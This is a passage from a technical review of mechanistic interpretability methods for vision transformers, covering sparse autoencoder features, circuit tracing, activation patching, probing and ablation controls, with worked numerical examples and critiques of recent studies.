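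Akash and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that the classifier reads the CLS token, which they left unchanged and which already carried information from the earlier blocks. The second is that the maps were diffuse. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the one for "cold blooded" highlighted the rock and water around a crocodile. Maps for a few colours and textures were better, such as the one for "yellow peel" on a banana.

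The first reason also undermines the two high scores. If the model gives the same answer with the concepts removed, it would probably give the same answer with a bad reconstruction, so 98% agreement doesn't show that the phrases capture the hidden states. A simple control would replace the patch tokens with their average over many images while keeping the CLS token. If agreement stays near 98%, the test can't distinguish a good description from no description. The deletion score also can't show whether the concepts mattered in earlier blocks, before their information reached the CLS token.

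## Splitting hidden states into sparse features

In the last experiment, a language model supplied the concept phrases before anyone had looked at the hidden states. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions, called features, from the hidden states alone, and people try to name them afterwards. Features can therefore stand for things that nobody thought to label, such as the foreheads of animals. The names are still guesses, and several recent studies test how good they are.

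### Why single neurons have several meanings

A neuron here is one coordinate of a hidden state or of a layer's output. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties than it has coordinates. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) describes superposition as efficient compression that makes the network's coordinates impossible to interpret.

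A space with 768 coordinates can have only 768 exactly perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. If any one token has only a few of the properties, the small overlaps between directions cause little interference. The drawback is that each property spans many coordinates, and each coordinate helps represent many properties.

Suppose that a network stores three properties in two coordinates, with stripes along (1, 0), fur along (−0.5, 0.87) and grass along (−0.5, −0.87). A first coordinate of −1 can then mean fur at strength 2, grass at strength 2, or both at strength 1. The first coordinate therefore has no single meaning, even though each of the three directions represents one property.

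### The autoencoder, with a small example

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions. The common TopK version rewrites a hidden state $x$ as follows:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b, \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

The encoder $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ computes one score per feature. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each remaining score $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$. The decoder multiplies each activation by its feature's direction $d_j$, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and adds up the results. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset $b$, without labels, to bring the sum $\hat{x}$ close to $x$.

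Take the three directions above, use them as the rows of the encoder too, and set $b$ to zero. (The 0.87 stands for 0.866.)

| Hidden state | Stripes | Fur | Grass | $k$ | Reconstruction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.1) | 2.00 | −0.91 | −1.09 | 1 | (2, 0) | 0.01 |
| (1.5, 0.87) | 1.50 | 0.00 | −1.50 | 2 | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 |

The first hidden state is almost pure stripes, and one feature reconstructs it well. The second is stripes at strength 2 plus fur at strength 1, but the autoencoder misses the fur. The two directions partly oppose each other, so the stripes subtract exactly 1 from the fur score. Training can reduce this interference by making the encoder's rows differ from the decoder's directions, and directions in 768 dimensions can overlap much less. Still, an activation of zero does not prove that the property is missing from the hidden state.

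Some features never become active during training. A common remedy is a second, smaller loss term that trains these "dead" features to reconstruct what the active ones miss. Instead of using a fixed $k$, older autoencoders set negative scores to zero and add a penalty $\lambda \sum_j |z_j|$ to the loss, which pushes most activations to zero.

### Layer, tokens, number of features and $k$

Each autoencoder covers one layer. An autoencoder for a late layer may be enough to answer a single question about the output, but following an error through the network requires one for every layer. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses one per layer for a label-trained ViT-B/16, CLIP and DINOv2.

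The choice of training tokens also affects the autoencoder. That study trained on all tokens, including the CLS token and any registers. In a ViT-B/16, only one in 197 training examples is then a CLS token, so an autoencoder can have a low average loss and still reconstruct CLS tokens badly. Because the classifier uses the CLS token, the loss on it should be checked separately. So should the loss on misclassified images, which are also a small part of the data.

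Researchers have not agreed on a standard number of features or value of $k$. The residual replacement researchers tried many combinations and accepted those that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained. Deeper layers generally needed more features or a larger $k$, except the last two. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 32,000 features and $k = 8$ for the base DINOv2 model and explained over 88% of the variance. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) used 7,680 features and $k = 38$ for base-size models. In each case, the unexplained variance could contain the detail that an error depends on.

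More features are not always better. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists known failures. One concept can split into several features, or concepts that often occur together can merge into one. In feature absorption, a general feature stops responding in cases that a more specialised feature covers. For example, a "horns" feature might not respond to impalas because an "impala" feature covers them. An analyst who saw this in a misclassified image could wrongly conclude that the network had missed the horns.

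### What people found at each depth

The residual replacement researchers annotated 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all, which implies 11 layers per model. Annotators usually look at the images that activate a feature most strongly, but this fails in early layers, where a feature may respond to a single patch in a large photograph. The researchers therefore also showed annotators the patches that activated the feature most strongly, the images' classes and a classifier readout of the feature.

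Before annotating, they compared features with neurons in a blind test. For each layer, they rated 640 randomly chosen visualisations as interpretable (1), perhaps interpretable (0.5) or not interpretable (0). Sixteen people without experience in the field did the same task. Both groups gave features higher ratings than neurons in every layer.

The early features were very local. One in layer 0 responded to L-shaped corners that lay well within a patch, but not to the same corners when they fell across several patches. By layer 5, one feature responded to the foreheads of many different animals. CLIP and DINOv2 showed a similar progression from colours and lines to objects.

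The researchers studied two groups of features more closely. Curve detectors in the early layers each responded to curves at a particular angle, which the researchers confirmed with artificial images. Together, these detectors covered all angles. Position detectors responded to certain rows, columns or single patches, whatever the image showed. In deeper layers, the areas they responded to became more diffuse. A feature that is active along the lower edge of every image that strongly activates it may therefore be responding to position rather than to grass or floors.

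Features in the middle layers got lower ratings than those in early and late layers. The researchers attribute this to abstract content that takes effort to recognise, such as the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene. The middle layers still contain substantial information. Yu and colleagues found that clusters of patches matched labelled regions best around these layers, and Sanghavi's probes for edges and depth also did well there. These layers may hold intermediate results for which people have no everyday words.

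### Joining features into a circuit

A list of active features doesn't show which ones produced the answer. The residual replacement model links features in neighbouring layers into a graph, averaging each feature's activation over all tokens to keep the graph small. The importance of the link from an earlier feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ is

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

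Here $m$ is the score of the class in question minus the mean score of all classes, and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over many images. The product estimates how much $m$ would change, by way of $d$ alone, if $u$ returned to its median. A circuit for one image then takes three steps:

1. In the last layer, pick the features that matter most for the class score.
2. In the layer before, pick the features with the strongest combined links to those already chosen.
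3. Repeat until the first layer.

Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, so the researchers also correct them. With three features per layer, the circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple is easy to read. Layers 0 to 5 contain features for green. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6 and become features for round fruit by layer 8. In layer 9, a feature that responds only to Granny Smiths combines colour and shape, and it dominates the decision from there on.

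To test such circuits, the researchers set everything outside the circuit to its median and measured how much of the class score remained. They averaged this share, which they call faithfulness, over 1,500 images and many circuit sizes.

| Circuit made of | ViT-B/16 | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Selected features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

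Selected features do much better than selected neurons, which is good evidence that features are more useful units. However, the averages include circuits far larger than the readable ones, so the 94.1% doesn't apply to the apple diagram, which has three features per layer. The reverse test, which removes the circuit and keeps the rest, is less informative because removing random features from the ViT already scored 78.1%, compared with 99.6% for removing the selected ones.

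Averaging over tokens also discards where each feature occurred in the image. For the impala mistaken for an ibex, a circuit might contain "curved horns" and "rock", but it would not show whether the horn activation came from the animal or from a branch behind it. The method also skips the attention and MLP layers, capturing their effects only through gradients. It can reveal an unexpected feature, such as graffiti in the circuit for "freight car", more easily than a wrong combination of expected features.

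### Treating a feature as a hypothesis

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, treat a feature's name as a hypothesis about the model's behaviour and test it with an intervention:

1. Encode the hidden state and reconstruct it.
2. Store the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Change the activation of one feature, for example to zero.
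4. Decode the changed activations.
5. Add $e$ back.
6. Run the rest of the model and compare the outputs.

Step 5 matters because the model would otherwise also react to the autoencoder's mistakes. With the error restored, changing feature $j$ from $z_j$ to $z_j'$ has a simple effect on the hidden state:

$$x' = x + (z_j' - z_j)\,d_j$$

The intervention moves the token along one direction and changes nothing else, which tests whether that direction affects the output. The feature's name is right only if the output changes as the name implies.

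Stevens and colleagues selected the wing in a photograph of a blue jay and found a feature that activated most strongly on images of blue feathers. When they suppressed it in layer 11 of a CLIP model, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. They also suppressed a "sand" feature in every patch of a beach scene, using a DINOv2 model that labelled the scene's regions. The model then labelled the sandy areas "earth, ground" and "water", while its labels for other areas hardly changed.

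These results are persuasive because the new answers are so specific. But they are hand-picked examples, and a systematic test would also subtract random directions of the same length. The intervention in layer 11 comes very late in a 12-layer model, so it can't show how the network recognised the blue feathers.

Stevens and colleagues also compared the features of CLIP and DINOv2. One CLIP feature responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another responded to accidents in both photographs and cartoons. The closest DINOv2 features didn't respond reliably to these concepts, and the best candidate for "Brazil" responded most strongly to lamps. CLIP plausibly learns such concepts from captions. Failing to find a feature in DINOv2 is weaker evidence about what the model represents than finding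 one in CLIP, since an autoencoder may split a concept or fail to learn it even if the model represents it.

### Where a feature fires and what makes it fire

Most feature labels come from looking at the patches where the feature's activation is highest. But attention mixes information across the image, so the cause can be in other patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trace an activation back to the input by treating it as the model's output and using an attribution method to calculate how much each image patch contributed to it.

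In a CLIP ViT-L/14, one feature was most active on an empty patch of floor. Han and colleagues traced this activation to spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the picture. The feature depended on both, so they called it "despair". Another feature seemed to respond to open mouths but also depended on the eyes and nose, which suggested that it represented a roaring face.

One test of the traces started with a blank image and added patches in order of importance. Patches chosen by tracing restored the feature's activation faster than patches chosen by activation strength. The advantage was large for features active far from the patches that caused them, and smaller for local features. A few patches on a blank background are an unusual input, but this was true for both methods.

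To see how common the problem is, Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features of every layer by hand. Before layer 9, mismatches between location and cause were rare and occurred only in the CLS token. In layer 22, they affected about 14% of features. With 100 features, the standard error of that figure is about 3.5 percentage points, and identifying mismatches involved subjective judgement. Some mismatches could also come from the artefact tokens that store information about the whole image, so it would be worth marking high-norm tokens first.

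Fel and colleagues found a related pattern in DINOv2. For many ImageNet classes, the features most important for classification included one that was active almost everywhere except on the object. This feature disappeared when they removed the object from the image, which suggests that it was not simply detecting background. They call these "Elsewhere" features and suggest that such features mean "the object is in this image, but not here". They also allow that the network may simply spread evidence for the object over other tokens.

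Either way, a map of such a feature would mislead someone looking for shortcuts. A feature that supports "ibex" may be active on the rocks around an impala but depend entirely on the animal, and the map would then make it look as if the model relied on the rocks. Covering the animal and the rocks separately would show which of them the feature depends on.

### Would random features do as well?

A sparse autoencoder always produces features, and some will look meaningful by chance. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They first built artificial hidden states with 100 coordinates, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions. They then tried to recover the directions with four kinds of autoencoder.

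When all directions were equally common, three of the four kinds explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions; one found 3 out of 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four kinds explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. A low reconstruction loss is therefore weak evidence that the features are the right ones. Rare properties are the most likely to be missing, which is a problem for studying errors because they often involve unusual images.

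The second test used language models. Korznikov and colleagues fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values and trained only the rest. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at predicting known concepts from single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 at using features to edit the model's knowledge.

One of the baselines is only partly random. Each direction starts at random and can move as long as its cosine similarity to its starting point stays at 0.8 or higher. It can therefore turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to the start. The results still show that the usual scores aren't enough to validate an autoencoder, since a partly random one scores nearly the same, but they don't show that trained features are meaningless.

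In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) found a clearer difference for vision. ImageNet's classes belong to a hierarchy in which, for example, orcas and grey whales are both whales. For each feature, the team found the smallest category containing all the classes the feature responds to, then calculated what share of that category's classes those were. Across all 40 layers of a DINOv2 model, 479 features covered more than 99% of their category, compared with 6 random directions and no neurons.

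The contrast is large, but the 479 features come from a total of 491,520, or about one in a thousand. Also, a feature that responds to only one class automatically scores 100%. In layer 36, 90 features fully covered a category of several classes, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments. Random directions are also an easy baseline to beat because nothing makes them sparse, and an untrained autoencoder with the same $k$ would be a harder one.

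### Comparing features with annotated concepts

Klotz and colleagues used untrained autoencoders as their baseline and human annotations as the standard. They count a feature as "on" in an image if its activation is above zero, and compare this with labels such as "striped belly". The F1 score measures the match:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of images where both the feature and the label are present, $FP$ counts images with only the feature, and $FN$ counts images with only the label. Suppose 20 birds have striped bellies, and a feature is on for 12 of them and for 3 birds without stripes. Its score is 24/(24 + 3 + 8) = 0.69. If a second feature is on for 6 of the remaining 8 striped birds and 1 new bird without stripes, the pair scores 36/(36 + 4 + 2) = 0.86. The method keeps adding features until the score stops improving. It then subtracts the score of an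 untrained autoencoder of the same size, because a larger set is more likely to match a label by chance.

A feature can match a label well through correlation alone. If striped birds usually sit on reeds, a feature for reeds will match the label "striped". Klotz and colleagues therefore generated pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a solid belly and a striped one. When the belly changes from solid to striped, the features matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off.

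Of the measures they evaluated, only the match with annotations and this switching test reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Larger sets of features matched the annotations better but tended to do worse on the image pairs, so the team recommends moderate sizes.

The method combines features with "or", so a group counts as on if any member is on. This suits a concept split into separate cases, such as stripes on different kinds of birds, but not one that requires two features at once, such as a striped belly. If one feature stands for stripes and another for bellies, "stripes or belly" also includes a bird with striped wings. A low score could then mean that the network represents the parts separately, and the study of conjunction errors depends on this distinction.

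Chiaburu and colleagues replaced fixed annotations with a language model. Another model captions 16 squares of each image, and the language model uses the captions and a feature's activations to generate a hypothesis about what the feature responds to. It then predicts the feature's activations on other images, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. In one configuration the score was 0.35, and it fell to −0.01 when the team shuffled the captions. The scores also correlated moderately with those of human participants (0.62), but this check covered only 14 images and two features.

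Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset, the mean score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, although every autoencoder explained at least 89% of the variance. Common quality measures mostly did not agree with this score or with each other. The TopK autoencoders had the lowest scores, but about 20% of their features were active at a time, which is too often for them to be very specific. In the setup of Colin and colleagues, 0.5% were active at a time.

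### Asking people to point and describe

Colin and colleagues compared six vision transformers in experiments with human participants. They first showed a flaw in an older kind of test, in which participants see images that activate a unit strongly and weakly, then choose which of two new images also activates it. When they replaced the strongly activating images with uninformative ones, accuracy should have fallen to 50%. It was still 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a ViT-B/32, because people could rule out the wrong answer. Correcting for this reversed the ranking of the two models.

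Their own test asks participants to locate or describe a feature, so they cannot succeed by ruling out a wrong answer. For 559 varied images, the researchers took the three features that mattered most to each model's prediction. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a feature, heatmaps of the relevant areas and an artificial image that also activates it strongly. One group then clicked where they expected the feature in a new photograph. A click at a point of average relevance scores 50 and a click at the peak scores 100. Another group described the feature in words. The researchers used CLIP to measure how well each description fitted the strongly activating images, with a chance level of 0.19, and a text model to measure how well different people's descriptions agreed. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

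| Model | Pointing | Fit of description | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Every model's median score was above chance for pointing and for the fit of descriptions, but the label-trained ViT-B scored better than the four newer models of its size on every measure of understanding. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though they pointed least accurately and agreed with each other least on them. An analyst's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they have understood a feature, particularly for DINOv2.

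How concentrated the relevant areas were best predicted how understandable a model's features were (rank correlation 0.91 with pointing and 0.99 with the fit of descriptions), while accuracy on ImageNet did not predict it. The comparison covers only six models, and the heatmaps used to measure concentration also determine the pointing score. All the autoencoders were trained on ImageNet, which may favour models trained on ImageNet labels. Still, the ranking suggests that error analysis with sparse features is easier to start on a label-trained ViT than on DINOv2.

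### Regions instead of directions

Everything so far assumes that a concept is a direction and that a larger activation means more of the concept. Fel and colleagues started from this assumption with DINOv2 and came to doubt it. Many pairs of their 32,000 features were more similar than random directions would be, and the features used for one task lay close together. For example, the 50 features most important for dividing an image into regions were all active along the edges of objects. A few features were active in almost every token and encoded position, which doesn't fit the idea that all features are rare. The tokens of a single image also formed smooth, low-dimensional shapes, even after the team removed position information.

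They propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis as an alternative. Under this view, the network has several groups of typical points, called archetypes. One group might contain kinds of animals, another colours and a third textures. A token takes a weighted average within each of a few groups and adds the averages:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_j w_{ij}\,a_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

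Here $S$ is the set of groups in use and $a_{ij}$ is archetype $j$ of group $i$. Suppose one group has the archetypes (0, 0) and (4, 0), and another has (0, 0) and (0, 2). The possible tokens fill a 4 × 2 rectangle. Weights of 0.25 and 0.75 in the first group and 0.5 each in the second give the token (3, 1). The rectangle is a Minkowski sum, the set formed by adding every point of one region to every point of another.

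In this picture, a concept is a region near an archetype. Moving a token to the right makes it more like (4, 0) only until it reaches the edge of the rectangle, whereas the linear view has no such limit. Past the edge, the token is outside the range the network normally produces.

The architecture partly supports this idea. Attention weights are positive and sum to 1, so each head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, and the layer adds the results of its heads. But a hidden state also contains the MLP updates and everything from earlier blocks, so this argument establishes the structure only for the attention update.

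Fel and colleagues add three observations from real tokens. A straight line between two tokens leaves the region where other tokens lie, while a path through neighbouring tokens stays within it. About ten archetypes per image reconstruct its tokens at least as well as the sparse autoencoder does. The weights of the archetypes fall into groups, as the hypothesis predicts. The reconstruction comparison is uneven if the ten archetypes can be fitted to each image separately, since the autoencoder uses the same features for all images. The grouping depends on the method, because the activations of the sparse features showed no clear groups.

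Several results support the linear view. Eight features out of 32,000 can reconstruct most of a DINOv2 token, most pairs of features are close to perpendicular, and subtracting a single direction changed "sand" to "earth" and "water". Circuits of selected features also preserved far more of the class score than circuits of neurons. These results don't rule out the region view, because a short step along a direction can look the same under both views.

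Larger steps might separate the two, and Fel and colleagues point out that the effect of strengthening a feature often levels off or reverses. Levelling off alone doesn't settle the question, because layer normalisation rescales every token and so limits the effect of adding more of one direction, even if concepts are directions. A better test would be to compare a step towards a real archetype with an equally long step along a feature's direction.

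If the hypothesis is right, an analyst can't identify the groups with certainty from the hidden states of one layer. A side of length 4 in the rectangle could come from one group or from two groups of length 2 each, and the tokens would be the same. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and the outputs of single heads to narrow the possibilities. For the impala, an analyst would also ask how close the token lies to typical impalas and typical ibexes, rather than whether an "ibex" feature is active, and could measure those distances without an autoencoder.

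## Testing whether the model uses what can be read

To test whether a model uses what a readout finds, the analyst changes a hidden state, runs the remaining blocks, and compares the new answer with the original.

### What to replace, and with what

Ablation replaces a state with something uninformative. Zero ablation overwrites it with zeros. Mean ablation uses its average over many images, which is usually better because zero is not a special value for the network. Shuffling, also called resample ablation, uses the corresponding state from a different image, so the replacement is at least a state the model has produced.

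All of these remove everything the state holds. If ablating a token on an impala's horns changes the answer, the model may have needed their shape, their colour or something the token had picked up elsewhere. Activation patching is more specific because the analyst chooses the image that supplies the replacement. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure for language models. For images it works like this:

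1. Choose two images that differ only in the property of interest.
2. Run the model on the source image and store its hidden states.
3. Run the model on the target image, but after block $b$ overwrite token $i$ with the stored one.
4. Run the remaining blocks and measure how far the answer has moved towards the source's answer.
5. Repeat for other tokens and blocks.

The usual measure is the difference $d$ between two class scores, such as "impala" minus "ibex". The share of the gap that the patch closes is

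$$R = \frac{d_{\mathrm{patched}} - d_{\mathrm{target}}}{d_{\mathrm{source}} - d_{\mathrm{target}}}$$

It is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if the patch reproduces the source's score difference. Accuracy is a poorer measure because it misses every shift too small to change the top class. But $d$ can rise because the patch lowers the "ibex" score without raising the "impala" score, so both scores need checking.

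Patching can only find states involved in processing the difference between the two images. In text, one can swap a word, but removing an object from a photograph leaves a hole. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) use ImageNet photographs in which software has cut out the object and filled the gap with plausible background, so little else changes.

The direction of copying also matters. Copying a state from an intact image into a corrupted one tests whether that state is enough to restore the answer, while copying the other way tests whether the model needs it. Suppose the horns and the coat each add 1 to a total in the intact image and 0 in the corrupted one. Copying one of the two states gives a total of 1 in either direction. If the model needs a total of 1 to answer "impala", copying one state restores the answer, but corrupting one state does no harm.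 If it needs 2, copying one state doesn't restore the answer, and corrupting either one breaks it. An analyst who copies in only one direction can therefore miss both states.

### A model that counts

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied patching and probing to the same network. They made 1,000 artificial images containing 1 to 10 objects, with 100 images for each count. The objects were black squares that filled exactly one patch and rectangles that filled three. They then fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ViT-B/32 to predict the count, and it reached 100% accuracy on both training and test images.

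Their main example pairs an image containing a square A and a rectangle B with a copy of the image with B removed. The model answers 2 for the first and 1 for the second. They ran six experiments, each at every depth.

| Copied tokens | Source → target | Effect on the answer | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object B | two objects → one | 1 becomes 2 | early blocks |
| Empty patches in B's place | one object → two | 2 becomes 1 | early blocks |
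| Object A | two objects → one | 1 becomes 2 | middle blocks |
| Object A | one object → two | 2 becomes 1 | middle blocks |
| CLS token | two objects → one | 1 becomes 2 | last blocks |
| CLS token | one object → two | 2 becomes 1 | last blocks |

The experiments with object A are surprising because copying its token adds no object to the target, yet the model counts one more. A looks the same and sits in the same place in both images, so its token can differ only in the information it contains from the rest of the image.

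Huang and Chang also trained separate linear probes to predict the count from one object token, one background token and the CLS token of each image. All the probes did poorly in the early blocks. In the middle blocks, accuracy on the CLS token rose sharply to over 90%, while accuracy on object tokens climbed slowly and stayed well below that. Object tokens passed 90% only in the last blocks, where patching them no longer changed the answer. By contrast, the count was readable from the CLS token many blocks before patching that token had any effect.

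The experiment covered 20 image pairs, some with more objects. In one pair, the source had a rectangle and three squares, and the target had only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's tokens from source to target raised the answer from 1 to 2 in blocks 7 to 9 and had no effect from block 10 on. Copying one square's token as well gave 3 in blocks 7 and 8, then 2 and then 1 in later blocks. Copying the rectangle and two squares never gave 4, the source's count. Object tokens in the middle blocks move the answer towards the source's count but don't fully determine it.

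Huang and Chang tentatively infer from the patching and probing results how the count moves through the model. In the early blocks, each object token holds local evidence, so adding or removing an object there changes the count. In the middle blocks, attention draws on the object tokens, which hold only traces of the total. The CLS token already holds a fairly accurate count, but attention is still updating it, so new information from the patches can override a copied CLS token. In the last blocks, the count has spread to both object and background tokens, but attention no longer moves it to the CLS token, whose answer is already fixed. Cutting the attention from the CLS token to the object tokens, block by block, would test this account.

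Over 90% accuracy on test images leaves little doubt that the late object tokens contain the count. The model no longer uses these tokens after the very last block, so the informative failures are in the blocks just before it. The evidence is weaker that middle object tokens steer the answer without encoding the count. The probes had only about 750 training images for tokens of 768 numbers, so they may have overfitted. They were also trained to predict only the total. A token that records the presence of another object to the right could raise the answer by one and still be a poor guide to whether the total is 6 or 7.

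### Shuffling the CLS token in pretrained models

A counting model trained on black shapes could be a special case. A blog post from January 2026, *Lab Note: Early information in ViT CLS tokens is not used*, reports a simpler test on ImageNet photographs with five pretrained models: a label-trained ViT-B/16, DeiT, BEiT, DINOv2 and CLIP. The experimenter shuffled the CLS tokens at a chosen layer among the images in a random batch of 128 and measured the accuracy of the final answers. The experimenter also used linear probes to measure how well the class could be decoded from the same tokens.

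Probe accuracy rose gradually with depth in every model, but shuffling the CLS tokens between images had no visible effect on the models' classifications until the last layers.

How far this extends to the last layers depends on which tokens each model classifies from. The ViT-B/16 uses only the CLS token. The DeiT version averages the predictions from the CLS token and an extra "distillation" token, and the DINOv2 classifier joins the CLS token to the average of the patch tokens. In those two, accuracy can survive a late shuffle because the other source is intact, so the experimenter repeated the test with that source switched off. DeiT then lost accuracy only when the shuffle took place in the later layers, while DINOv2 lost a roughly constant amount wherever it took place. Both still tolerated early shuffling.

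Shuffling had the least effect on CLIP in this setup, hardly mattering at any depth, but this result describes the added classifier and not CLIP as people normally use it. The classifier averaged CLIP's patch tokens and did not use the CLS token, the source of CLIP's own image vector. The classifier was also poor, and a probe on the last CLS token did better.

The title of *Lab Note* slightly overstates the result for the other models too. Their unchanged accuracy shows that they don't need the early class information in the CLS token, since later blocks can supply it again from the patches, but that information might still shift the scores a little in normal operation. Even so, if the CLS token of the misclassified impala already favours "ibex" after block 4, that reading is probably a symptom of the error, and the patch tokens are the place to look for the cause.

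### Relations between objects

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in an earlier study of same-different judgements, *Beyond the Doors of Perception*. They fine-tuned vision transformers on two tasks. The easier task is to decide whether two objects match in both shape and colour. The harder one is to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, which requires judging each pair and then comparing the judgements.

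In a CLIP-pretrained ViT-B/16, attention from an object's tokens went mostly to the same object in the first half of the network, and then to the object it was being compared with. To find out what the first half produces, the team trained an intervention to search the hidden states for a subspace (a set of directions) that holds only colour or only shape. Copying the colour subspace from one image to another could change the model's answer from "different" to "same" without affecting shape. This worked in the early layers, but from layer 5 on it did no better than chance.

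For the harder task, a linear probe read the judgement about each pair almost perfectly from about layer 5 to the end of the network. The team then added the probe's direction for "different" to the tokens of a matching pair. At layer 5 this reliably made the model treat the pair as different, but deeper in the network the success rate fell steeply while the probe stayed accurate. As a control, they added the direction for the judgement the pair already had. This had little effect, so merely adding a direction to the tokens does not flip answers. A probe trained only on layer 9 would therefore have read the judgement perfectly, even though the model had already finished using it.

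Encouraging the two stages during training can also repair failures. A vision transformer trained from scratch on the harder task stayed at chance, with 50.1% test accuracy. Adding training terms that encouraged separate codes for shape and colour raised this to 54.4%, while adding terms that encouraged the staged attention pattern left it at 50.1%. Adding both raised it to 94.1%. A model can fail because it lacks suitable object codes, because it doesn't compare them, or both, and its wrong answers look alike in each case. The two stages were clear in CLIP and DINOv2, but less clear or absent in some other models.

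### Concept circuits

Patching whole tokens shows where the relevant information is, but not what it represents. Work from 2026 combines interventions with sparse features. *Inside the Visual Mind* (2026) builds concept circuits from sparse autoencoders, while other studies use transcoders. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so its features approximate what the layer does as well as what a state contains.

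*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) uses a version whose features can write to all later MLP layers. To calculate the weight of the link from feature $s$ to feature $t$, the researchers sum what $s$ writes over the layers in between and take the dot product of that sum with the pattern that $t$ detects. These weights are the same for every image. Two features can have a strong link but almost never be active together, so they multiply each weight by how often both are active.

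They tested the result by replacing the ten most strongly linked concepts for a class with their averages, for 50 ImageNet classes.

| Model | Unchanged | Ten linked concepts ablated | Ten random concepts ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60% | 22% | 66% |
| DINO | 76% | 62% | 73% |
| ViT trained on labels | 70% | 44% | 66% |

The random control makes this good evidence that the selected concepts matter, though the evidence is much weaker for DINO than for CLIP. Ablating random concepts may also change little because they are only weakly active on these images. The same study used a stricter control on Waterbirds, where ablating concepts tied to the background raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 48% to 71%, while ablating the same number of other strongly active concepts lowered it to 22%. Chen, Li and Peng acknowledge that their method captures attention only indirectly and that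 the graphs are not fully causal. This is a serious gap for explaining errors in which attention combines the wrong information.

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, traced how CLIP recognises abstract ideas in icons, such as "angry" from a face and a flame. They added random noise to the features on the paths that contributed most. Strong noise on features carrying half of the total contribution reduced the probability of the correct label about sevenfold, while the same noise on matched random features had almost no effect. Keeping these paths alone was not enough to restore the score nearly in full; they also had to keep another 3–4% of the features outside them. They caution that other paths may also matter.

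### When the intervention changes nothing

The simplest explanation for a null result is that the model doesn't use the information. Alternatively, the model may hold the same information elsewhere, or later layers may override the change.

Models often hold copies of the same information in several places. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) reports that patching any single head of an image encoder hardly restored a model's answers about spatial relations, while patching the encoder's whole output restored 98% to 100%. The information had to pass through the encoder, but no single head carried enough of it. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, found the same effect in a network that mixes attention with another kind of layer. Ablating one of its six attention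 layers lowered accuracy by 0.49 percentage points on average. Ablating all six lowered it by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the single losses.

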